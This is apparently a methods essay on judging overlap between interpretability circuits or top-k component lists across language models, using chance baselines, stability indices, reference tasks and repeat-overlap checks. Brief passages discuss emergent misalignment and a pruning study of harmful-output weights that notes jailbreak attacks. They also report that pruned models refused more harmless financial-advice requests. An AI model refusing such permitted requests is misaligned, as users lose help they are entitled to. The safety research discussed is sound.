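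### Chance overlap

Suppose two models have the same n components, and one picks k of them at random for each model. A component in the first set has a probability of k/n of also being in the second. The first set has k components, so the expected number in common is k²/n. The probability of exactly m in common follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{n-k}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

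The numerator counts the ways to pick m components from the first model's set and the other k − m from outside it. The denominator counts all possible sets of k components. Adding up P for the observed m and every larger value gives the p-value of the hypergeometric test.

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, or 672 heads. Pandere and colleagues found that its base and tuned versions shared eight of their top ten heads. Two random sets of ten heads would share 100/672, or about 0.15 heads, on average. The probability that they would share eight or more is about (45 × 218,791)/(4.84 × 10²¹), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small for the overlap to be a coincidence.

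But the test is very easy to pass. With 672 heads, two random top tens share at least two heads less than 1% of the time. So two models that share only two of their top ten heads (J = 0.11) would pass at the 1% level, though hardly anyone would say they work in the same way.

Chance overlap is less negligible for long lists. If each set holds a fraction f of all components, random sets share about f²n of them and have (2f − f²)n distinct components between them, so

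$$J \approx \frac{f^2}{2f-f^2} = \frac{f}{2-f}.$$

This gives an expected J of 0.005 when each set holds 1% of the components, 0.05 for 10%, 0.18 for 30% and 0.33 for 50%. A J of 0.33 is therefore far above chance for a top ten, but it is the level expected by chance when each list contains half the model's components.

Some indices subtract chance overlap directly. They come from work on feature selection, where a statistician picks a few useful variables out of many and wants to know whether new data would lead to the same choice. Ludmila Kuncheva proposed the best-known one in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007):

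$$I = \frac{m - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}.$$

The index is 1 for identical sets, about 0 for random sets, and negative for sets that overlap less than expected by chance. If two top-10 lists from a total of 672 heads share eight heads, the index is (8 − 0.15)/(10 − 0.15), or 0.80. If two lists each contain half the model's heads and have a J of 0.33, the index is 0.

Nogueira and Brown (2016), in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, listed the properties such an index should have and found that Pearson correlation has all of them. Here, each set is written as a row of n zeros and ones, with a one for each selected component, and the index is the correlation between the two rows. It equals Kuncheva's index when the sets are the same size, but it also works for sets of different sizes.

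Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended the idea to any number of sets. If M models each have a top-k set, and a fraction $p_i$ of these sets contain component i, the index is

$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{n}\right)},$$

where $\bar k$ is the average size of the sets. The numerator measures how much the models disagree about each component, and the denominator is the disagreement expected from random selection. With two sets of equal size, the formula again reduces to Kuncheva's. It also comes with confidence intervals, which are useful when there are several fine-tuned models or repeated runs to compare.

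All these indices correct for one alternative only, in which every component is equally likely to make the list.

### Why real components are not random draws

Some components are more likely than others to make the list, for at least three reasons. Some matter for almost anything a model does, such as an early MLP block that processes every token before later layers use it. A fine-tuned model also inherits its parent's layout, so components with a large influence before tuning mostly keep it afterwards, even if tuning changed the step that decides the behaviour. Finally, a scoring method may favour one kind of component, and there may be few of that kind.

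Gemma-2-2B, one of the models Li and Subramani studied, is an extreme case of the last problem. It has 208 heads and only 26 MLP blocks. At a 10% cut, a typical task's circuit has about 23 components, about 22 of them MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 from all 234 components would have a J of about 0.05, but two from the 26 MLP blocks would share 18.6 on average, for a J of about 0.73. The circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks in Gemma-2-2B and its tuned version had a J between 0.62 and 1.00. Much of this overlap would have arisen however the tasks worked, because the method selected nearly all of the MLP blocks each time.

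Individual neurons are far more numerous, but their top-k lists also overlap more than random draws would. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 0.1% of MLP neurons across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks from the same area had a mean J of 0.129. Tasks from different areas had a mean J of 0.03, which is about 60 times the chance overlap of 0.0005. For lists of 2,000 neurons out of two million, a J of 0.03 means that two tasks share about 117 neurons, compared with two expected by chance.

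That overlap would be overwhelmingly significant under a hypergeometric test. But when Han and colleagues disabled one task's top neurons and tested the model on a task from another area, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points on average, compared with 25.9 points when the second task came from the same area. Overlap that is certainly not due to chance can still contribute little to the model's performance on either task.

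### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Li and Subramani provide the most direct evidence on how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. They studied Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering the easy and hard sets of multiple-choice science questions in ARC.

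For each task, they scored the components on 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG. The results below are for circuits made of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They found one set of circuits among heads and MLP blocks and another among MLP neurons, then ablated them on 200 other prompts.

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks looked good by two common standards, consistency and necessity. In the median case, 88.6% of the components important for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. The circuits were also necessary for most tasks. Setting a circuit's outputs to zero lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, and the difference averaged 56% of the original accuracy.

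Li and Subramani also ablated the other tasks' circuits. On average, removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when outputs were replaced with zeros, and by 1.6 points more when they were replaced with averages. The random control alone was therefore not enough to show that each circuit was the mechanism for its task.

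The circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index (J) of 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their components. Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance, would still be about 0.7. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is a common way for a head to do very little. Another attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in a sentence about two people.

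Some of the overlap may be real reuse of a general computation, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. Models might well apply the same copying or retrieval step to many tasks. But that overlap would not identify what is particular to any one behaviour. To look for task-specific components, Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one task used, this time counting only components on every prompt's list. Ablating the components exclusive to a task generally damaged other tasks about as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. An overlap score would give these components no more weight than the general-purpose ones.

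They then repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which uses the same differences in activation as EAP-IG but computes the gradients by modified rules. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average J of only 0.23. This is lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, so changing the method altered the list more than changing the task did. Some of the overlap between two models scored with the same method may therefore come from the method itself. The reference overlap also depends on the method. With RelP, circuits for different tasks had an average J of about 0.38. A reference from another study therefore can't replace one computed with the same method and cut.

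The results for neurons were almost the reverse:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's list that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit rather than another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| J between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 on average | At most 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks |
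| Average J between EAP-IG and RelP on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The circuits for the two ARC tasks had a J of 0.35 to 0.56 at the neuron level. A J of 0.4 would therefore be remarkable for neurons but not for heads and MLP blocks. Neurons also have a drawback, because a circuit that covers 3.9% of what matters for a typical prompt describes the task poorly, even if ablating it does specific damage.

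The neurons that recur across prompts may also reflect the prompts' wording more than the computation. Ablating the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma-2-2B using learned features, which behaved much like neurons. Removing the 256 features that most name prompts had in common did not hurt performance, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. They concluded that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

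These comparisons are all between tasks within one model. They carry over best to a base model and its tuned version, because a general-purpose head keeps the same number in both. Two models trained from separate random starts would probably have a much lower reference overlap for heads, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. This doesn't apply to MLP blocks, since each layer has only one.

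### Choosing a better reference

Reference overlap can be lower than 0.56. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with a task about the colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, for a J of 0.78. They took this as evidence of a largely shared process and supported that conclusion by working out what the heads did. Making four heads behave as they do on the name task also raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

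For comparison, they traced circuits for two less similar tasks, choosing a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. The year circuit had 18 components and shared three with the name circuit and four with the colour circuit. The capital circuit had 16 and shared four with each. These overlaps are 17 to 25% of the smaller circuit, or a J of roughly 0.1, so 0.78 is impressive by comparison.

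The low reference is probably due partly to the method. For the name and colour tasks, Merullo and colleagues traced only connections between heads, leaving out the MLP blocks that make up most of the common core in the Llama model that Li and Subramani studied. The overlap also varied with model size. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. A reference measured in one model may therefore not hold in another.

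The most useful baseline for comparing two models pairs one model's list for the task in question with the other model's list for an unrelated task. Suppose the claim is that a base model and its tuned version handle false prompts in the same way. The baseline is then the overlap between the base model's list for false prompts and the tuned model's list for a task such as addition. General-purpose components and the layout inherited from the base model both contribute to this overlap, but a mechanism for false prompts does not. If the baseline is as high as the overlap for false prompts in both models, the original result is not evidence of a shared mechanism specific to false prompts.

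With several tasks, one can test whether the overlap depends on the task. For example, six tasks in two models give 36 comparisons, six of them between lists for the same task. There are 720 ways to pair each of the first model's lists with a different one of the second's. If the task made no difference, the correct pairing would have a 1 in 720 chance of having the highest total overlap. Han and colleagues used the same principle within single models: they shuffled the tasks' labels 10,000 times to check that tasks from the same area overlapped more than expected by chance. Such a test can show that the lists are specific to the task, but a task-specific component could still work differently in the second model.

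The reference tasks should resemble the task of interest in wording and format. Under RelP, the circuits for the colour questions and the two ARC tasks, which are all multiple choice, had a J of 0.46 to 0.86, well above the 0.38 average for all tasks. Reference tasks in a different format would set the expected overlap too low, and overlap due to format might then look like evidence of a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues had the same concern about shared vocabulary, since social reasoning tasks all mention people and feelings. They repeated their analysis on GPT-2, which represents such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. The GPT-2 analysis separated language from the other areas but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone probably does not explain the pattern in the larger models.

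A benign fine-tune is a better reference when the claim is about something fine-tuning introduced. For example, two models may become broadly misaligned after training on different harmful datasets, which is called emergent misalignment. Their top heads may match because both models acquired the same bad mechanism, or because both inherited the same heads from their shared parent. One can train a third copy of the parent on harmless data for about as long, score all three on the same prompts, and check whether the misaligned models overlap more with each other than with the harmless one. The parent itself would be a less suitable reference, because fine-tuning on any data moves some heads up or down the list.

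Random sets are still useful if they match the real ones in layer and type. Suppose one model's list contains $a_g$ components from group g, the other's contains $b_g$, and the group has $n_g$ members in total. The expected number in common is then

$$\sum_g \frac{a_g\,b_g}{n_g}.$$

Matching by layer and type raised the expected J for the MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B from 0.05 to 0.73. It usually makes less difference for heads. If the top ten heads of both Llama models were all in the same seven layers, which contain 168 heads, the expected number in common would rise from 0.15 to 0.6. The probability of eight or more in common would rise from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. Matching removes a crude error, but it cannot account for particular heads that are important for everything.

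### Harmful responses, with trivia as a baseline

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same weights to produce different kinds of harmful text, such as malware and instructions for hurting people. They studied individual weights, which are finer than the components discussed so far, and used an unrelated task as a reference.

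The researchers scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on a harmful response, which estimates how much worse the model would get at producing that response if the weight were zero. They also scored the weights on ordinary instructions. From the top weights for harmful responses, they excluded any that were also among the top weights for ordinary instructions, then set the remaining top weights to zero. This removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the model's weights but sharply reduced harmful responses under several attacks designed to get around the model's refusals.

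In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially across layers. The overlap between a harmful category and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was close to zero. Without the TriviaQA comparison, weights that the model needs for any fluent answer could have explained the overlap between malware and physical harm.

The TriviaQA reference is somewhat too favourable, though. Orgad and colleagues had already excluded the weights that matter most for ordinary text, and harmful responses and trivia answers would be most likely to share those weights. Excluding them makes a near-zero overlap with trivia less surprising, although the filtering is sensible because it also removes general-purpose weights from the comparison between harmful categories. TriviaQA answers are also short facts, whereas the harmful responses are long and often give instructions.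 Harmless instructions of similar length would have been a harder test, particularly because the pruned models also refused more harmless requests for financial advice.

Their ablations do not depend on this reference. Pruning the weights found with one category of harm also reduced harmful responses in categories held out of the scoring data. Pruning the next-ranked weights or a random set of weights of similar magnitude did not have the same effect. This is good evidence for a shared component of harmful generation within one model. They did not test whether another model uses the same weights.

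### The 74.5% overlap between a language model and a vision-language model

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, report one of the highest overlaps between two models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images. The models shared 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons that were important in either, for a J of 0.745. They concluded that the two models share machinery for multi-step reasoning, and that these neurons can be used to transfer reasoning ability from the text model to the other.

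The overlap is far above the J of about 0.002 expected from random sets of the same sizes drawn from all neurons. A "neuron" here is a single row or column of an attention or MLP weight matrix, and each model has roughly 1.2 million of them. But the shared neurons are concentrated in the matrices that compute attention keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. Each model has only 14,336 key outputs, 512 in each of its 28 layers. If every important neuron were one of these, random sets would have a J of about 0.24. Random sets with the same distribution across matrices as the real ones would probably have a lower J, since some of the important neurons are elsewhere, but it would be much closer to 0.24 than to 0.002.

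Even 0.24 is well below 0.745, so type alone does not explain the result. The way Cui and colleagues selected the neurons is a bigger problem. They counted a neuron as important if switching it off changed the model's internal output by more than a set amount on every prompt. They did not contrast right answers with wrong ones, or reasoning with other text. This rule favours neurons that have a large effect whatever the prompt, and two models built on the same Qwen2.5 language model can be expected to share many of them.

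They don't report the overlap for an unrelated task. One could repeat the procedure with image captions or small talk instead of mathematics problems, then compare one model's neurons for mathematics with the other's neurons for the unrelated task. If the overlap were again around 0.7, the original result would not be specific to reasoning.

When Cui and colleagues switched off the shared neurons, scores fell to zero on every benchmark, while switching off equally many random neurons from the same layers and matrices did moderate damage. They interpret this as evidence that the shared neurons are both necessary for reasoning and specific to it. But the benchmarks included POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a picture. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The neurons are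 clearly necessary, but the experiment is evidence against their being specific to reasoning.

The other evidence has a similar gap. Cui and colleagues amplified neurons and looked at which words became more frequent. On this basis, they classed 96.3% of neurons in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, so these percentages need to be compared with those for neurons that the models do not share. They also added part of the difference between the two models' weights to the vision-language model, changing only the shared neurons. Its score for solutions on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 37.5 to 42.1. This suggests that the text model's weights can help the vision-language model. To show that the shared neurons are special, one would also need to change an equal number of unshared neurons in the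 same way.

A second pair, LLaVA-Next-8B and a DeepSeek version of Llama 3, had a J of 0.48. Common ancestry is a likely explanation here too, because Cui and colleagues list Llama 3 as the backbone of LLaVA-Next-8B. They nevertheless treat the two models as having different language backbones, which would make the overlap hard to explain by inheritance.

### How much an overlap should change one's mind

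A likelihood ratio can express the difference between these baselines. It is the probability of the observed overlap if the models share a mechanism, divided by the probability of that overlap if they don't. Multiplying the prior odds of a shared mechanism by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In the example with eight shared heads out of ten, the numerator of the ratio can be estimated by assuming that, when two models share a mechanism, each of the first model's top ten heads independently has an 80% chance of being in the second's. The probability of exactly eight shared heads is then 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.30. The denominator depends on the alternative. For random sets, it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a reference task, one can use the same formula with the shared fraction observed in that task. Li and Subramani's average J of 0.56 corresponds to a shared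 fraction of 0.72, which gives 45 × 0.72⁸ × 0.28², or 0.25.

| Alternative to a shared mechanism | Probability of eight shared heads | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared mechanism, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | Practically 100% |
| Reference tasks share 20% of heads | 0.00007 | 4,100 | 99.98% |
| Reference tasks share 50% of heads | 0.044 | 6.9 | 87% |
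| Reference tasks share 72% of heads | 0.25 | 1.2 | 54% |

The overlap is the same in every row. It looks like proof when compared with random sets, but it would raise someone's confidence in a shared mechanism only from 50% to 54% if the reference were as high as Li and Subramani's. Their figure includes MLP blocks and comes from comparisons within one model, so we don't know which row applies to the two Llama models. Pandere and colleagues' hypergeometric test rules out the first alternative, but choosing among the other three would require measuring the overlap for unrelated tasks in the same two models.

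The exact ratios depend on the assumed 80% and on treating heads as independent. Heads that work together tend to enter or leave a top ten together, which spreads out the possible overlaps under both hypotheses and usually makes any single value less informative. It is better to use the observed spread of overlaps across many reference tasks than a formula. Estimating the numerator of the likelihood ratio would also require some pairs of models known to share a mechanism.

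## How much the ranking changes within a single model

A low overlap between two models may mean only that the rankings are noisy. Checking this requires the repeat overlap, which is the overlap between two top-k sets computed for the same model and behaviour using different data, random seeds or attribution methods.

Suppose a model has a true top-k set, the one that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. Any estimate of this set includes each true member with probability p = 0.8, and wrong entries fill the remaining places. Now take two models with exactly the same true set and score each of them once. A given true member is on both lists with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the wrong entries rarely coincide, the lists share about 64% of their entries, so

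$$J \approx \frac{p^2}{2-p^2} = \frac{0.64}{1.36} = 0.47.$$

Under Pandere and colleagues' thresholds, these identical models would fall in the unclassified band between "same heads" and "new heads". Each estimate would need to contain 89% of the true members to reach a J of 0.67, and 95% to reach 0.82.

The same reasoning gives a rough correction. If the true sets of models A and B share a fraction s, the estimated lists share about $s\,p_A\,p_B$. Repeating the measurement within each model gives shared fractions of $r_A = p_A^2$ and $r_B = p_B^2$, so

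$$s \approx \frac{\text{shared fraction between the models}}{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}.$$

If the shared fraction is 0.57 between the models (J = 0.40) and 0.64 within each, s is about 0.89. The two models would then be much more alike than a J of 0.40 suggests.

This correction assumes that the errors in the two lists are independent. They aren't if both models are scored on the same prompts, because an unusual prompt can put the same wrong component on both lists. The overlap between two models can then exceed the repeat overlap within either model. It is fairer to score model A on one half of the prompts and model B on the other, and to measure repeat overlap between the same halves.

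### Different prompts

An attribution score is usually an average over prompts, and a component's effect can differ a lot from one prompt to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small on two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and a date with a later year. When they patched every edge for every prompt, without approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. With EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so EAP adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts.

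Whether this disturbs the ranking depends on how far apart the scores are. Let Δ be the average difference between two components' scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. By the usual normal approximation, putting the two in the right order with 95% probability takes about

$$n = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

prompts. If σ is five times Δ, 68 prompts are enough. If it is twenty times Δ, one needs 1,084. A few components with very large effects will therefore settle at the top of the list quickly, while components near the cut may keep changing places with their neighbours.

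Méloux and colleagues tested the effect on whole circuits by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling prompts with replacement, and extracted a circuit from each. The average J between pairs of circuits was:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | not reported | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Name completion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
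| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average was 0.56. GPT-2's circuit for agreement had a perfect score, but that means less because the circuit consisted of a single edge. Without it, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean J of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only the single-edge circuit reaches it.

Some of these circuits described the model poorly, but that doesn't seem to fully explain their instability. On name completion, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. The circuits for the later-year task did so on only 21% of prompts and were about as unstable.

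Repeat overlap was higher, at 0.79 on average, when the researchers used fresh datasets instead of bootstrap samples, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The gap between bootstrap samples and fresh datasets is puzzling because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size. Some other difference between the set-ups is probably responsible. The base Llama's circuits for name completion disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with fresh datasets. The 0.56 figure therefore can't be treated as the repeat overlap of edge circuits in general.

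Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and the method together. The rankings were not random, since only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. But the circuits often differed in which of those 464 edges they included. Only 94 edges were in at least 30% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%.

More data helps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B on Python programming problems, using between 10 and 378 of them. Their score measures how consistently a neuron pushes in the same direction as the block it belongs to, so it is not an estimate of the neuron's effect on the answer. They took the top 1% of neurons in each layer and compared each smaller sample's selection with the one from all 378 problems:

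| Problems used | J with the full sample, MLP neurons | J with the full sample, attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The method records every token the model generates, about 260 per problem, so ten problems yield about 2,600 tokens. The MLP list from ten problems still had a J of only 0.58 with the final list, so tokens from the same answer evidently don't count as independent observations.

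These figures overstate the overlap between two separate samples, because each smaller sample is part of the full one. For a simple average, the variance of the difference between a sample of N problems and the full 378 is proportional to 1/N − 1/378, while the variance of the difference between two separate samples of N problems is proportional to 2/N. The second variance is 2.7 times as large as the first at N = 100 and almost ten times as large at N = 300. The table therefore shows how quickly the list approaches the one from all 378 problems, but two researchers who each use a separate sample of 100 problems should expect an overlap below 0.82.

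### Different runs

The least repeatable rankings here come from scoring single generations. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that get stuck in loops when asked for long lists. One model, asked for the 88 constellations, filled 41 places with "Volans". The researchers scored neurons by their estimated effect on the probability of the repeated token. To check the rankings, they captured six loops in each of two models, E4B and 31B, and ranked the neurons of one layer separately for each loop.

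Loops from the same prompt had an average top-100 overlap of 0.10 in E4B and 0.21 in 31B. Loops from different prompts overlapped almost as much, at 0.08 and 0.20. The E4B layer has 10,240 neurons, so chance overlap would be about 0.01 or less. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but hardly any of the overlap is specific to the prompt. Two loops from one prompt may repeat different words, which would change the target of the score. Averaging over many loops would presumably give steadier lists.

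Lazaridis and colleagues took candidate neurons from the unstable rankings, tested edits to them on complete generations, and kept the edits that worked best. The final edit for E4B switched off three neurons. On new prompts and seeds, loops across four edited Gemma models fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 generations, mostly because of improvements in E4B and 31B. An unstable ranking can therefore contain components that matter, but it would be useless for comparing two models, because even E4B and an exact copy of it would have an overlap of 0.1.

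Lists based on hundreds of examples can be much steadier, at least for attention heads. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that two protein language models use to fill in a missing amino acid when the same stretch of protein occurs twice. They ran the search five times with different random seeds. Each seed drew a new set of 500 sequences for scoring but left the model unchanged, so these runs test the effect of changing the data, not of retraining.

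| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Heads selected in at least one run | 180 | 124 |
| Of these, selected in at least four | 149 (83%) | 102 (82%) |
| Neurons selected in at least one run | 9,461 | 19,233 |
| Of these, selected in at least four | 3,394 (36%) | 3,510 (18%) |

An average run selected 158 heads in ESM-3, which together with the counts above implies a J of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. Pomerants and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer, whether or not the layer had a natural cut-off there. They suggest that neurons did worse partly for this reason and partly because some neurons may matter only for particular sequences. To be equally reliable, a comparison of two models by their neurons would have needed far more data than one by their heads.

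### Different scoring methods

Collecting more prompts does not remove disagreement between attribution methods. Before the study of circuits, researchers who explain predictions by scoring input features had this problem too. They named it the "disagreement problem" after noticing that popular methods often picked different top features for the same prediction, with no agreed way to decide between them. Methods that score internal components also disagree. For example, the J between EAP-IG and relevance patching was 0.23 on the same task.

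Méloux and colleagues extracted seven circuits per task from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by varying the settings within one family of methods, then compared each with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On the later-year task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Changing only the ablation, from average values to values from a corrupted prompt, gave a circuit with 16 edges and a J of 0.57. Since 16/28 is 0.57, the smaller circuit must lie inside the larger one, and the low J reflects only the difference in size. When they also summarised scores by their median across prompts instead of their sum, the circuit had 10 edges, only three of which were in the median circuit, and J fell to 0.09. All three circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure of quality gave no reason to prefer one of them.

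The settings mattered less for subject-verb agreement, where J with the median circuit was between 0.53 and 1. Pomerants and colleagues also got fairly consistent results when they changed how they corrupted the protein sequences, with 83% of the neurons found using one kind of corruption turning up again with another. No standard correction exists for the choice of method, so one has to test its effect on each task.

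Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, provide an extreme case. In four language models, they looked for MLP neurons whose activity distinguishes false answers to medical questions from correct ones. They measured activity both as the neuron's raw activation at an intermediate step and as the size of its contribution to the output of its MLP block, which also depends on a second internal signal and on the neuron's output weights. They then ranked the neurons in a layer by how well each one separated false from correct answers.

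The two top-50 lists shared one, one, two and four neurons in the four models, so J ranged from 0.01 to 0.04. Yet classifiers trained on the two measures performed almost equally well, with AUROCs that differed by at most about 0.005. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

The ranking seems to change because many neurons carry the same information. In BioMistral-7B, 500 neurons picked at random gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier. When hundreds of neurons are about equally informative, small differences between measures determine which 50 come first. This ranking also measured detection rather than causal effect. When Vankadaru and colleagues altered the selected neurons, the models' answers changed only slightly more than when they altered random ones, and the difference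 was not statistically significant. Rankings by causal effect may be less arbitrary, but this example shows that a top-k list can look meaningful even when almost any other list would work as well.

### Why similar components change places

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some instability is unavoidable when input features are correlated, because no feature ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it orders the features as the model's own attribution scores do, stable if it stays the same after retraining with a different random seed, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. The theorem's main condition is that training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders.

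To prove this, suppose a ranking is faithful, complete and stable. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two features above the other, say income above debt in a model that predicts loan defaults. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every retrained model. But by assumption, one of those models relies more on debt, so the ranking is not faithful for that model.

A single model's scores give a faithful and complete ranking, but retraining can reverse the order of a correlated pair up to half the time. Averaging the scores of many models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. Caraker and colleagues report that averaging 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%.

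When two features are correlated, a small accident in training can have a large effect on their scores. Gradient boosting builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, and whichever feature is used first absorbs most of the signal the two share. In the idealised case, its score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.8, the ratio is 2.8, even though the features are equally good predictors. With the lasso, a regression method that drops redundant features, the ratio is infinite because the dropped feature's score is zero.

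The theorem doesn't apply directly to repeat overlap, because "stable" in the theorem means stable under retraining, while repeat overlap concerns one fixed model. A ranking based on exact scores for that model on a fixed set of prompts can be faithful, complete and perfectly repeatable. Extending the theorem to heads or neurons would require showing that two corresponding components can rank in opposite orders in equally good models, and it isn't clear which components correspond when models are trained separately.

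Two heads in the same model that do nearly the same work will tend to have nearly the same average score, so Δ is small and it takes many prompts to order them reliably. If the top-k cutoff falls between them, which head is included will depend on the sample of prompts. Scoring both heads on the same prompts helps a little, because their scores then rise and fall together and the difference between them varies less.

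Methods that search for the best set of components are probably more vulnerable than methods that score each component separately. Once the set includes one of the two heads, the other adds little, so the search may keep only one, much as the lasso does. Separate scoring would give both heads similar scores and often select both, unless each compensates for the other so well that disabling either one alone has no visible effect.

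### Measuring repeat overlap

The simplest check is to split the prompts into two random halves, make a list from each, and compute the overlap between the lists. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* applied this check to the edges that five models use to grade a text from 1 to 5. For each model and task, it made ten random splits and compared the top 100 edges from the two halves. It used the same number of examples for every model on a given task, so that no model would look more reliable just because it had more data. Each half contained roughly 70 to 95 pairs of prompts.

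Average J ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, while random sets of edges stayed below 0.07. Both extremes came from grading Yelp reviews, with Gemma-3-12B lowest and Qwen2.5-14B highest. When the researchers used all 500 available examples for Gemma-3-12B, its J rose to 0.47. The same cut on the same task can produce a usable list in one model and a very noisy one in another. This is a good reason to measure repeat overlap in both models before comparing them.

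Gemma-3-27B, the largest model in the study, had a J of only 0.34 for edges when it graded the grammar of sentences. For the heads and MLP blocks that those edges connect, J was 0.65. The researchers interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the model has several equivalent routes through the same components and different ones happen to rank highest in each half of the data. That is plausible, but overlap is also easier to achieve among a few components than among the many edges between them. Either way, an edge overlap of 0.34 between this model and another would not be evidence of a difference.

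The study also used split-half overlap as a baseline for other comparisons. When the researchers reworded the instruction given to Qwen2.5-7B on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the old and new lists of 200 edges had a J of 0.75. Two halves of the original data gave 0.65 to 0.70, so rewording changed the list no more than a new sample would have. The reworded version probably scored higher than the split halves because its list drew on more examples. Split-half overlap is computed from lists made with half the data, so it tends to underestimate the reliability of the full list.

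Such checks often need little computation. A researcher who saves the scores for each prompt can average them again for any half or bootstrap sample of the prompts without rerunning the model. For 390,000 edges and 1,000 prompts, the scores take up about 1.6 gigabytes. The checks need much more computation when the length of the list depends on faithfulness, because the researcher then has to test a new series of circuits for every sample.

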